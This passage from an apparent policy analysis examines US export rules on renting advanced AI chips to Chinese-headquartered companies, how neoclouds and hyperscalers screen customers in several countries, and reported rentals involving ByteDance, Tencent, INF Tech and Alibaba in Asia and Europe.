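If the Singapore company rented 2,000 GPUs through Azure in one of Nscale's European buildings, Nscale's customer would be Microsoft, and Nscale might never hear of the Singapore company. Microsoft would deal with the Singapore company but would learn about the Hangzhou group only if Microsoft's staff traced the company's ownership. Nscale would be in much the same position as Microsoft was with its software resellers.

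CoreWeave's published contracts leave it little room to investigate further. One clause reproduced by Law Insider bars CoreWeave from accessing customer data except to serve the customer "or its End User", or as the law requires. The clause allows for customers who serve other people, but does not give CoreWeave a general right to use the data to identify them. The legal exception might help if BIS demanded the information. It less clearly covers the "robust due diligence" that BIS expects, because an expectation may not be a legal requirement. CoreWeave can still ask the customer directly, since the clause concerns only data.

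Contracts also differ in who counts as the customer. CoreWeave's agreement with Meta covers Meta Platforms "and its Affiliates", so a company that Meta buys later could start using the GPUs without signing its own contract. The opening of CoreWeave's bare-metal agreement with OpenAI names only OpenAI OpCo, LLC.

Having Microsoft screen the final users may well be an improvement, because few neoclouds could match its multilingual investigation team. A restricted customer that applies through Azure faces Azure's checks even if a neocloud owns the data center. Weaknesses in the neocloud's own screening of small customers therefore don't affect the capacity that Microsoft rents from it and resells.

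This arrangement leaves Microsoft with the information, although the neocloud may need the license because the November rule also covers indirect access. The GB300's processors are at least as powerful as the B200, so 334 of them, less than 0.2 percent of the GPUs in the Nscale contract, would cross the threshold. Microsoft could rent that many to Chinese-headquartered companies without anyone at Nscale noticing a change in the power or network readings.

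Nscale would need a license only if it had knowledge of those rentals, and it might have none. But a neocloud would have a weaker defense if it knew Azure served Chinese-headquartered companies and chose never to ask whether they were using its GPUs. CoreWeave also has a financial reason to be careful, because its prospectus, as quoted by CRN, warned investors that changes in the "laws or regulations applicable to Microsoft" could hurt its business.

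A neocloud could deal with this without learning the names of Azure's customers. Its contract could require Microsoft to certify each quarter the total TPP in the neocloud's buildings that Chinese-headquartered companies had used, and to warn the neocloud before the total reached 12 million. The neocloud would then have time to apply for a license.

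## Data centers and companies that span several countries

Nebius is based in Amsterdam, trades on Nasdaq, and has data centers in Finland, the United States and elsewhere. A customer could sign a contract in Singapore to rent its chips on behalf of a parent company in Hangzhou. The laws that apply to such a rental depend on where the chips are, where the customer signs, and where the provider and the customer's ultimate parent have their headquarters.

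### Four locations

The chips' location determines whether the supplier needs a US license to send them there and which country's regulators can enter the building. The location of the provider's headquarters determines which country's sanctions law binds it directly. Where the contract is signed affects which courts hear a dispute and which privacy law covers the customer's staff, but it has little effect on export controls unless the customer is in an embargoed country. The location of the parent company's headquarters matters most for large rentals, because section 744.24 depends on it.

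Suppose a US provider buys 2,000 H100s for a site in Norway and rents them to a company that signs the contract in Singapore and has a Japanese parent. This arrangement needs no US license. The table shows four variations on it.

| Change | Effect on US licenses | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| The chips go to Malaysia | Needed for the destination, unless the US provider qualifies for an exclusion | Malaysian law governs the site |
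| The chips go to Malaysia and the provider is Dutch | Needed for the destination | EU sanctions law binds the provider directly |
| The customer signs in Dublin | None | EU privacy law may apply |
| The customer's parent is in Hangzhou | Needed under section 744.24 | None |

A restricted group therefore gains nothing under section 744.24 by signing through Dublin instead of Singapore. Signing through Shanghai could matter even for a Japanese group, because a Shanghai subsidiary with its own management might count as headquartered in China. That subsidiary would need closer examination than a branch office run from Tokyo.

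The headquarters test also applies to providers when they receive chips. In guidance dated May 31, BIS (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied to companies outside China with a Chinese parent. Some companies may have thought it had lapsed, because the AI Diffusion Rule moved it to a different part of the regulations and BIS then announced that it would not enforce that rule. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns exporters not to rely on a recipient's address in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates.

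### The license requirement for five countries

Since November 19, 2026, anyone sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil has needed a US license, unless an exclusion applies. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, meaning chips may end up with someone other than the declared buyer. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

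This requirement is separate from section 744.24 and does not depend on who the data center's customers are. If a Malaysian hospital group bought chips to analyze its own scans, its supplier would need to get a license. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian company selling used GPUs to another Malaysian company would have to consider it.

Whether a license is required depends on where the chips are going. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) describes the rule as requiring companies in the five countries to apply for licenses, but a Singaporean cloud provider that puts its chips in Norway does not need one under this rule. Chips already running in Singapore do not need a new license just because they are there, so the requirement mainly limits how fast providers can expand in the five countries.

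The exclusion is for companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. According to Morrison Foerster, it can apply to the company that receives the chips or to the end user, and whoever exports or transfers the chips has to report the transaction. AWS can therefore expand in Malaysia without waiting for a license, as long as its suppliers file the reports.

The same rule restores older license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Morrison Foerster mentions the US-headquarters exclusion only for the five newly added countries. AWS may therefore be able to bring chips into Malaysia more easily than into the Emirates, even if it screens customers the same way in both countries.

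### One Malaysian site under four operators

A hypothetical data center in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, will hold 2,000 new H100s. Its operator could be AWS, CoreWeave, Nebius or a Malaysian company with no foreign parent.

| Operator | License to bring in the chips | License to rent all 2,000 to the Hangzhou group | Sanctions law that binds the operator directly |
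|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | No, if the supplier reports | Yes | US |
| CoreWeave | No, if the supplier reports | Yes | US |
| Nebius | Yes | Yes | EU and Dutch |
| Malaysian firm | Yes | Yes | Malaysian |

AWS and CoreWeave get the same treatment because the exclusion depends on where a company is headquartered, not on its size or how well it screens customers. CoreWeave can bring chips into Malaysia without a license, even though its standard terms do not require customers to say where their parent company is. Exoscale, the European cloud that does ask customers for this information, would need a license. The exclusion makes sense as a way to keep chips with companies that US authorities can easily reach, but it is a poor indicator of how carefully a company checks its customers.

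Nebius and the Malaysian firm would also face a government review that the two American companies avoid. Before the chips ship, BIS can ask who will use them and attach conditions to the license. It could forbid any rental, however small, to companies headquartered in China. With that condition on its license, the Malaysian firm could not rent any of the H100s to the Hangzhou group, while AWS could rent the group 700 without crossing the threshold in section 744.24, provided no linked site or other restricted customer pushed the total over it.

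The operator's ownership structure makes some cases harder. Nebius has US subsidiaries, and one of them might argue that it qualifies for the exclusion because its own headquarters is in the United States. BIS would presumably want to know whether managers in New York or Amsterdam ran the Malaysian business. A provider that relied on this argument without asking BIS first would take a considerable risk with its chip supply.

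The Malaysian firm could instead buy the chips and rent all of them to Microsoft. Microsoft would qualify if BIS treated it as the end user. But BIS has traditionally held that someone who uses a computer remotely does not receive the computer, so it could decide that the Malaysian firm is the end user. The safer arrangement is for Microsoft to own the chips and pay the Malaysian firm for space, power and cooling. Microsoft would then screen the customers.

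Sanctions obligations differ more between the operators. OFAC's rules bind AWS and CoreWeave, including their foreign branches. A Malaysian subsidiary is a separate company, and most US sanctions programs do not bind it directly, although those on Iran and Cuba do. Its American parent still cannot approve or assist a deal that would be illegal for the parent. Nebius and the Malaysian firm can also violate US sanctions if a deal involves a US bank, American staff or services from the United States, so few providers that charge in dollars are entirely outside OFAC's jurisdiction.

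None of these sanctions programs bars ordinary Chinese companies. For the Hangzhou group, the four operators differ mainly in how they get their chips and who could punish them for ignoring section 744.24.

### Nebius after the separation from Yandex

Nebius used to be Yandex N.V., the holding company of Russia's largest internet group. It was registered in the Netherlands and listed in New York, but most of its business, staff and management were in Russia. Nasdaq halted trading in its shares in February 2022, days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

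The sanctions targeted individuals, not the holding company. In March 2022 the European Union sanctioned Tigran Khudaverdyan, Yandex's deputy chief executive, and in June it sanctioned Arkady Volozh, the co-founder and chief executive. The EU accused Yandex of promoting state media in its search results and pushing down material critical of the Kremlin. Both men resigned. Volozh publicly condemned the invasion in August 2023, and the EU removed him from its list in March 2024.

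By then the company had agreed to leave Russia. In February 2024 it announced the sale of its Russian businesses for 475 billion rubles, then about $5.2 billion, to a group of Russian investors that included Yandex managers. The price reflected Moscow's rule that foreign companies sell Russian assets at a discount of at least half. The sale closed in July 2024. The Dutch company kept a data center in Finland, its international cloud business and several smaller ventures, and took the name Nebius Group. Volozh returned as chief executive, trading in its shares resumed that October, and Nvidia joined a $700 million investment in it in December.

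The buyers also needed screening. When it announced the deal, the company said that none of them was under US, EU or British sanctions. One was a fund linked to the oil company Lukoil, which OFAC put under full sanctions in October 2025, more than a year after the sale closed. A five-year GPU contract is much more exposed to such a change than a completed sale, because the provider would still be supplying the customer when the sanctions took effect.

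The separation also removed a serious obstacle to getting chips. Russia is in Country Group D:5, so the headquarters test applies to Russian groups as well as Chinese ones. Yandex N.V. could have pointed to its Dutch registration, but BIS would have had good reason to look at where its managers worked. A provider with the same structure today would have trouble buying H100s anywhere.

EU law helps explain why Nebius asks in its customer terms about Russian and Belarusian owners but not Chinese ones. EU sanctions bind Dutch companies such as Nebius wherever they operate, and since October 2025 they have also restricted some AI and high-performance computing services to Russian customers. The EU has no similar restriction on computing services for ordinary Chinese companies.

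Nebius, a Dutch provider, has signed most of its largest announced contracts with American companies. Its $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft uses a data center in New Jersey, and a contract with Meta worth about $3 billion followed in November 2025. A Dutch provider can therefore have much of its business, including customers and chips, in the United States, where US authorities could seize records without asking the Dutch government for help. Because Nebius is listed on Nasdaq, it also has to disclose serious legal risks to US investors, unlike a privately owned American neocloud.

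### Hyperscaler regions in China

AWS and Microsoft also serve Chinese customers from inside China, but through Chinese partners, because Chinese law generally prevents foreign companies from holding the license needed to run a public cloud on the mainland. AWS works with Sinnet in Beijing and NWCD in Ningxia, and Microsoft works with 21Vianet. The partner holds the license, signs the contracts with customers and operates the service using the American company's technology. Google Cloud has no region on the mainland.

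These regions are separate from the companies' global clouds. An ordinary AWS account does not work in the Beijing region, so a customer needs a separate account with the Chinese operator. The operator checks identity, partly because Chinese law requires real-name registration for many online services. It may well verify a customer's business license more reliably than a foreign cloud that accepts a payment card. But the operator has no reason to refuse a customer for having a Chinese parent company, and the Hangzhou group would be a normal customer.

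US controls affect these regions by restricting which chips can be shipped to them. Sending an advanced chip to Beijing requires a license, both because of the destination and because the operator is headquartered in China. Without a license, the regions can hold older or weaker chips, such as Nvidia's V100 and T4. They can also keep advanced chips that arrived legally before the controls covered them. These include A100s delivered before the October 2022 rules took effect and H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with those rules and sold in China until BIS tightened them a year later.

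The regions might get newer chips, up to about the H200, under the January 2026 policy on shipments to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions besides customer screening: the exporter has to certify that US supply is sufficient, a third party in the United States has to test the chips, and remote access must have safeguards. A Chinese cloud region could in principle meet these conditions, but its operator would have to screen remote users to satisfy an American agency.

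The Chinese government may not want H200 chips either. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Noah Tan's 2026 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the Chinese response to H200 exports as lukewarm and notes reports that China was considering its own import restrictions.

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could get better chips by renting abroad than by using an American cloud's region in China. The B200 has more than twice the total processing performance of the H200, and a foreign data center could rent it to the Hangzhou group in any quantity. Section 744.24 removes much of that advantage above its threshold. Below the threshold, the group can still rent a few hundred B200s in Norway, even though no one could send those chips to Beijing under the January policy.

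AWS, Microsoft and Google run their Hong Kong regions as part of their global clouds, without a mainland Chinese operator. A customer can use the same account in Hong Kong and Virginia, but the Hong Kong regions face the same limits on new chips as those in Beijing.

### What Malaysia and Singapore require

Malaysian trade controls focus on chips leaving the country, whereas section 744.24 focuses on who uses chips that stay. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance US AI chips or move them through the country. In November 2026, the government also said it would review chip shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Neither measure would stop the Hangzhou group from renting 2,000 GPUs in Johor, because the chips would stay in the data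 center.

Malaysia also requires cloud providers to hold a class license, a light form of registration concerned mainly with data security and users' interests. The license gives the regulator a company to contact if something goes wrong. It does not require providers to trace who owns their customers, so a regional provider could meet its local obligations without knowing that a customer's owner is in Hangzhou.

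The Malaysian government has nevertheless told operators to follow the American rule. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani planned to inform all 117 approved data center projects once the requirements were clear. He also wanted the US government to explain how the rule applied to services for third parties, the most important part for a cloud provider. He said he had received no evidence that tenants had illegally traded or re-exported chips, and that Malaysia could not "simply accuse" them.

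Malaysia acted faster when the United States named particular companies. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that after BIS put seven firms linked to several Southeast Asian countries on the Entity List, Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise every data center operator not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. This advice goes further than the Entity List, which has not traditionally covered computing time. But it applies only to the seven named firms, so an operator that followed it fully would still accept the Singapore company.

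Even though the companies were named, their locations caused confusion. One of those listed, PT Megaspeed International, is the Indonesian subsidiary of a Singaporean cloud company. Malaysia's trade ministry had to clarify that only two of the listed companies were Malaysian and that PT Megaspeed did not run or rent space in any data center in Malaysia.

Singapore controls exports of strategic goods under its own law. It has said that it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it will not let companies use their association with Singapore to evade them. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving server suppliers about where the machines would end up. The charges allowed Singapore to act on a suspected diversion of chips without enforcing American export law. A customer that told its cloud provider about its Chinese parent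 would not have committed that kind of fraud. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore is reviewing the new rule.

### Where host countries and the United States disagree

Malaysia says it recognizes only United Nations sanctions, none of which bar ordinary Chinese companies from renting chips. A Malaysian provider that turns away the Hangzhou group is therefore following a US requirement that the Malaysian government has urged it to respect but has not made law. If the group sued for breach of contract, the provider would need a clause that let it cancel because of US export rules. Without one, it might have to choose between paying damages in Malaysia and losing access to chips from the United States.

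Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1, 2026, that Malaysia would accept conditions on where American companies export chips they make in Malaysia. He said it would not accept rules that stopped companies based in China or elsewhere from investing there and making chips for their own markets. His examples concerned chip production, so it is unclear how far he would object to limits on cloud customers. The Straits Times reports that he also had concerns about the restrictions on overseas data centers.

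The money at stake makes it hard to take a firm stance in either direction. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) in data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the US rule threatens projects that depend on Chinese demand for AI. Noah Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's capacity under contracts of five to seven years. Many of these contracts may now need US licenses.

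Banks had begun to react before the rule came out. On November 13, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that bankers estimated about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centers were on hold. As lenders, these banks can demand an ownership chart that Malaysian law does not require.

BIS has also warned governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new chip license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Malaysia and Singapore therefore have reason to cooperate even where their own law does not require it. The threat is less useful for catching an individual customer, because a cooperative government may still not know who rents a particular cluster.

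### Does foreign registration weaken screening?

A provider registered outside the United States still has duties under section 744.24. BIS claims authority over the controlled chips themselves, so a Dutch or Malaysian provider that turns its cluster over to a restricted customer needs a license just as AWS would. Sanctions are a partial exception. A Malaysian firm that avoids dollars and American suppliers could legally serve some customers that AWS could not, although it would have few Nvidia chips to rent.

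Enforcement differs much more. US prosecutors can subpoena CoreWeave's emails, question its staff and bring charges in an American court. They would need Malaysia's help to do the same to a Malaysian firm, and BIS agents cannot inspect a building in Johor without Malaysian consent. The US may also struggle to collect a fine if the firm has no American assets.

BIS can cut off a company's supply on its own, which can be devastating. In 2018 it banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment, for breaking an earlier settlement over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks and paid another $1 billion to have the ban lifted. A neocloud that buys new GPUs every year is similarly exposed. The threat is weaker against a firm that has rented out its chips for five years and does not expect to buy more.

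In principle, weaker enforcement can lead to weaker screening, because a provider that expects no one to check has less reason to spend $50,000 tracing an owner. But the published terms do not show that foreign providers consistently ask less of customers. Exoscale and the Indian provider E2E Networks have stricter country rules on paper than CoreWeave. Both may be strict because they depend on American chips and cannot count on friendly treatment from American regulators.

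A provider's country of registration is also a poor guide to how much pressure US authorities can put on it. Nebius is Dutch, but its New Jersey site, its Nasdaq listing and its contracts with Microsoft and Meta give US authorities many ways to pressure it. They have far fewer with a small Malaysian firm that has one building and one Chinese anchor tenant. A regulator or chip supplier deciding which providers to examine first would find a provider's US assets and continuing need for chips more useful than its country of registration.

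A foreign provider can escape US export controls more completely by replacing its American chips. Noah Tan warns that the cost of screening may push foreign-owned data centers toward Chinese chips, in which case BIS could no longer threaten to cut off their supply. In May 2026, however, he noted that Chinese suppliers had a severe shortage of AI chips to export, so few providers could switch quickly.

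## Reported cases of clouds serving customers from restricted countries

In most reported cases of a cloud renting advanced chips to a Chinese company, the provider knew who the customer was and US law allowed the rental. The cases are therefore better evidence of which customers providers were willing to serve than of how well they check identities. The biggest reported rentals involve neoclouds and regional providers in Asia and Europe. Reports about Oracle and Amazon are older and less detailed.

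### Willing, permitted and unaware

News reports often don't distinguish between whether a provider was willing to serve a Chinese customer, whether the law permitted it, and whether the provider knew who the customer was. Only a finding that the provider didn't know suggests that its screening failed. Willingness is a business decision, and legality depends on the date, the customer and the location of the chips.

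A headline about a Chinese company getting banned chips could describe a cloud that knew its real customer or one that didn't. Suppose that in 2025 a Malaysian cloud rented out 2,000 H100s. It could have knowingly rented them to the hypothetical Hangzhou group, or rented them to the Singapore company without finding out who the parent was. The law permitted both rentals.

Some reports are misleading about where the chips are. PC Gamer wrote that chips rented by a Shanghai startup "made their way to China", although they are in Jakarta. Others make a legal rental sound like a violation. OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an AI-written database entry, describes a rental that broke no rule then in force, although its title suggests evasion.

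Smuggling is a separate problem. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* cites a late 2025 report by The Information that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using thousands of Blackwell chips that smugglers had shipped to China from data centers in Southeast Asia. Shipping the chips to China without a license was illegal, regardless of what the data center operators knew about their cloud customers.

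### ByteDance and Aolani in Malaysia

The largest reported arrangement is a plan for ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. The Wall Street Journal reported it in early 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, which summarizes the Journal's report, Aolani Cloud would own and operate 500 racks of 72 chips each, worth about $2.5 billion in total and supplied by the American server maker Aivres. ByteDance had been renting H100s from Aolani in Malaysia since February 2025.

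The Journal's sources said ByteDance wanted the new chips for research and development outside China and for customers abroad. This is plausible, since ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. Using the chips abroad would not exempt the rental from the November rule, though, because ByteDance is headquartered in Beijing.

Aolani's ownership is only partly public. Investors including K3 Ventures, a Singapore venture capital firm, set it up in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani told the Journal that it had about $100 million of hardware, so the new cluster would cost 25 times as much as its existing hardware. Tom's Hardware found it unclear who was funding the expansion and inferred that Aolani's main business was probably renting to ByteDance. Neither summary gives ByteDance's share of Aolani's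 revenue.

Who paid for the cluster matters legally because the headquarters test already applied to whoever received the chips. If ByteDance had paid for the cluster and controlled it in practice, BIS could have asked whether ByteDance was the real recipient. Aolani told the Journal that it followed all export rules and that its customers did not own the chips or have any claim on them.

Based on public information, the arrangement was legal at the time. Shipments to Malaysia did not usually need a license, and ByteDance was not on the Entity List. Nvidia said that the rules allowed such clouds "by design" and that its staff cleared every cloud partner before that partner could receive chips. Tom's Hardware wrote in a subheading that BIS was "on board", but it included no statement from BIS and seems to have inferred the agency's approval from the earlier H100 rental.

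The plan may have changed since then. In September 2026, Aolani (2026) announced that it would work with Nvidia to install 22,000 more GPUs in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, for a total of more than 48,000. Without the new GPUs, the total is about 26,000, well short of the 36,000 reported for ByteDance alone. ByteDance's order may have been reduced or delayed, or some of the new GPUs may be for ByteDance, although the announcement does not mention the company. The announcement also describes revenue sharing and credit support, which suggests that Nvidia may have a financial interest in how well Aolani does.

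### Tencent and Datasection in Japan and Australia

Datasection, a Japanese company, sold marketing services before it moved into AI infrastructure in 2024. MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection’s Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025) reposts a summary of a December 2025 Financial Times story, which reported that Datasection had more than $1.2 billion of contracts tied to Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat. A $406 million contract covers a site in Osaka and an $800 million contract covers one in Sydney, each for three years.

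Datasection ordered 5,000 B200s for Osaka and a first batch of 10,000 B300s, a more powerful chip, for Sydney. Many accounts wrongly describe this as a deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan. Tencent may not have access to all 15,000 chips. The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, wrote that the customer had access to "a significant portion" of them.

Datasection's contracts run through a Tokyo company called NowNaw, an arrangement meant to protect client data. Datasection probably still knows who its real customer is, although an intermediary like this can leave a provider unaware. Datasection announced that the chips were for one of the world's largest cloud companies. When Barron's asked whether that meant Tencent, its chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable.

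Tencent said that its use of cloud services was "both transparent and legal", and Datasection said that it complied with all laws. Ishihara also said that the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved the use of the GPUs. It is unclear what the department approved, because a Japanese company did not ordinarily need a US license to receive these chips in Japan or Australia.

A chip supplier would now have to examine Datasection's own ownership as well as its customers. Datasection planned to raise ¥50 billion by issuing warrants (rights to buy new shares) to First Plus Financial Holdings, a Singapore investor owned by a Chinese national. Ishihara said First Plus had given up its voting rights, and First Plus wants to keep its stake below one third. The owner's nationality does not make Datasection a Chinese company under the headquarters test, but a supplier would have to find out where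 the owner is and what influence First Plus has without votes.

### INF Tech and Indosat in Indonesia

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, rents chips in Jakarta from Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecom company. The Wall Street Journal reported the arrangement in November 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Indosat paid about $100 million for 32 racks containing 2,304 Blackwell chips and had installed them by October 2025.

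Aivres, which sold the servers and was also to supply Aolani, reportedly brought INF Tech to Indosat as a customer before Indosat bought the racks. Section 744.24 now relies on suppliers to act on what they know about a data center's customers. Aivres would have known about the Chinese customer from the start, but its sale depended on Indosat accepting that customer.

Aivres may also have a Chinese shareholder. PC Gamer, citing the Journal, reports that Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist since 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Aivres does not publish its ownership. As an American company, Aivres could still buy from Nvidia.

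A provider screening INF Tech would have had good reason to ask who else would use the chips. The startup's founder, Qi Yuan, is a US citizen who heads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. University representatives reportedly took part in the negotiations, although INF Tech signed the contract. Neither INF Tech nor Fudan was on the Entity List, and lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal.

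INF Tech said that it did no research with military applications and followed US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that all foreign customers, whether American or Chinese, went through the same regulation: "If it clears all the regulations, we support it." By his account, Indosat was willing to serve Chinese companies and relied on the law to determine which ones to refuse.

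Noah Tan argues in the Carnegie analysis that 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. That is fair for today's largest models, but the cluster has the total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,200 H100s. If INF Tech could use the cluster as efficiently as DeepSeek used its own chips, it could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about three weeks.

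### ByteDance and Nscale in Norway and Iceland

Nscale, the British neocloud that agreed to supply GPUs to Microsoft, has also depended heavily on ByteDance. In 2025 it approached lenders with an expected $2 billion contract under which ByteDance would rent GB200 chips in Norway, according to GuruFocus' *Startup Nscale Aims for $2.7 Billion AI Play*. ByteDance confirmed the talks but suggested the figure might be too high.

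*Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that ByteDance uses Nvidia chips at Nscale's data centers in Norway and Iceland. The prospectus for Nscale's planned stock market listing does not name the company's biggest customer, which once accounted for 73 percent of its revenue. Faisal identifies that customer as Spring, a ByteDance unit in Singapore.

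Spring closely resembles the hypothetical Singapore company, except that the Singapore company's parent was hard to find. ByteDance had openly acknowledged its talks with Nscale, so Nscale almost certainly knew ByteDance was involved. Nscale was also willing and permitted to serve Spring.

### Alibaba and ByteDance elsewhere in Southeast Asia

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese companies were training AI models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers (cited in 황, 2026, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*). Tan concludes that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on these chips for their most advanced models. The two companies use various providers and landlords, so this is more a pattern than a single case.

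DayOne, a Singapore landlord that builds and leases data centers, got 69 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer. 황 reports that Reuters presumed this customer to be ByteDance. The figure shows how much DayOne depends on one tenant, but not who owns the chips in its data centers.

Alibaba's arrangement in Johor is the hardest to classify. According to Tan Ai Leng in the Business Times, the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data center belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. If Speedmatrix owned the chips and rented them to Alibaba, the rental was probably legal, but delivering them would have needed a license if they were really Alibaba's. Speedmatrix and its Singapore parent, Megaspeed International, were among the seven firms that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026. The listing reflects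 official suspicion that companies were diverting chips, not a court finding that they did.

Some training may have happened without remote access. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had taken data to Malaysia to build models in local data centers and planned to take the finished models home. Fortune (2025) reported that the Malaysian government was checking the story. A provider that looked only for logins from China would miss customers who came in person.

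### Oracle and Amazon

The Information reported in 2024, citing two people with knowledge of the arrangement, that ByteDance had also rented some of Nvidia's best chips from Oracle inside the United States. The chips never left the country, so export controls did not prevent this. Oracle is much larger than Aolani or Datasection and sells a general-purpose cloud, so small GPU specialists were not the only providers willing to serve Chinese AI developers.

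Other Chinese companies wanted similar access. China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, sought a deal with other cloud providers, and Alibaba and Tencent talked to Nvidia about getting chips for data centers they would run themselves in the United States. The Information did not report that any of the three had obtained chips this way.

The evidence about Amazon comes mainly from public purchasing documents. In 2024, Reuters examined more than 50 Chinese tenders and found that at least 11 state-linked organizations had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Four named AWS, although they bought its services through Chinese intermediaries. Amazon said it complied with US law.

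Tenders are stronger evidence than unnamed sources in one respect, because the buyer wrote down what it wanted. But a tender can end without a purchase, and several of these purchases were very small. Shenzhen University, for example, spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to A100s and H100s. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, that would pay for one eight-GPU server for about two months.

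Because these sales went through intermediaries, they are the cases in which the cloud provider is most likely to have been unaware of the final user. AWS may have known only that it was selling to a reseller, while the reseller dealt with the university. But Amazon's marketing to Chinese organizations shows that it was willing to serve such customers in general, and the law generally allowed it to. Not knowing who the final user was therefore had few legal consequences, unless that user was under sanctions or used the service for a prohibited purpose.

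### How large the clusters are

Most of the Asian clusters with known sizes are many times larger than the 12 million TPP at which the November rule applies. The table counts every Blackwell chip as a B200 with a TPP of 36,000, which understates the TPP of the B300s in Sydney.

| Customer and provider | Location | Reported chips | Multiple of threshold | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and Aolani | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s, planned | 108 | Willing and permitted |
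| ByteDance, provider not named | Indonesia | More than 7,000 B200s, under discussion | At least 21 | Talks only |
| Tencent and Datasection | Osaka and Sydney | 5,000 B200s and 10,000 B300s | At least 45 if Tencent uses all of them | Willing and permitted |
| INF Tech and Indosat | Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwell chips | 7 | Willing and permitted |
| ByteDance and Nscale | Norway and Iceland | Number not reported | More than 1, since Nscale reportedly needs a license | Willing and permitted |
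| Alibaba and Speedmatrix | Johor | Number not reported | Unknown | Willing; legality depends on who owned the chips |
| ByteDance and Oracle | United States | Number not reported | Unknown | Willing and permitted |
| Shenzhen University and AWS | Not reported | Perhaps one server for two months | About 0.01 | Permitted; AWS may have been unaware |

The Osaka site alone would be 15 times the threshold and the Sydney site at least 30 times, so Datasection could not avoid the rule by keeping the two sites unconnected. The AWS purchase would matter only if it were counted as part of a total.

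The three finished or planned clusters with known sizes also differ greatly in importance, which a simple count of cases would hide. Aolani's would have more than 15 times as many chips as Indosat's.

### What has happened since the rule

Bloomberg reported on November 19 that Nscale would have to apply for a license to keep serving ByteDance, according to Faisal. Like other providers with existing services, Nscale has 90 days to obtain one, and BIS may refuse. The Information had reported that the planned rule would also require licenses for chip shipments to Norway and South Africa, but the final list of five countries includes neither. Nscale's difficulty in Norway therefore comes from its customer, not the site's location.

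Aolani's position is more complicated, and it is unclear whether ByteDance's plan can still go ahead. Aolani is headquartered in Singapore, so new chips for Malaysia now need a license no matter who will use them. Shipping chips to the Philippines does not by itself require a license, but renting a large number of them to ByteDance would. The September expansion could therefore go ahead more easily if Aolani found other customers for it.

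Datasection prepared for such a change by reserving the right to cancel its contracts if US or Chinese rules tightened. Ishihara said in 2025 that strong demand would make a lost customer easy to replace, and that at worst Datasection might have to stop operating for a week. He may be right, but several providers may soon be looking for replacement customers at once. There is no clear public account of whether Datasection has canceled any contracts, applied for a license or done neither.

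Tencent has been more open about the effect on its own work. Its president, Martin Lau, called the restrictions "unfortunate" and admitted that training the company's next model would take longer (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Alibaba told investors that the rule could affect some of its data center plans abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

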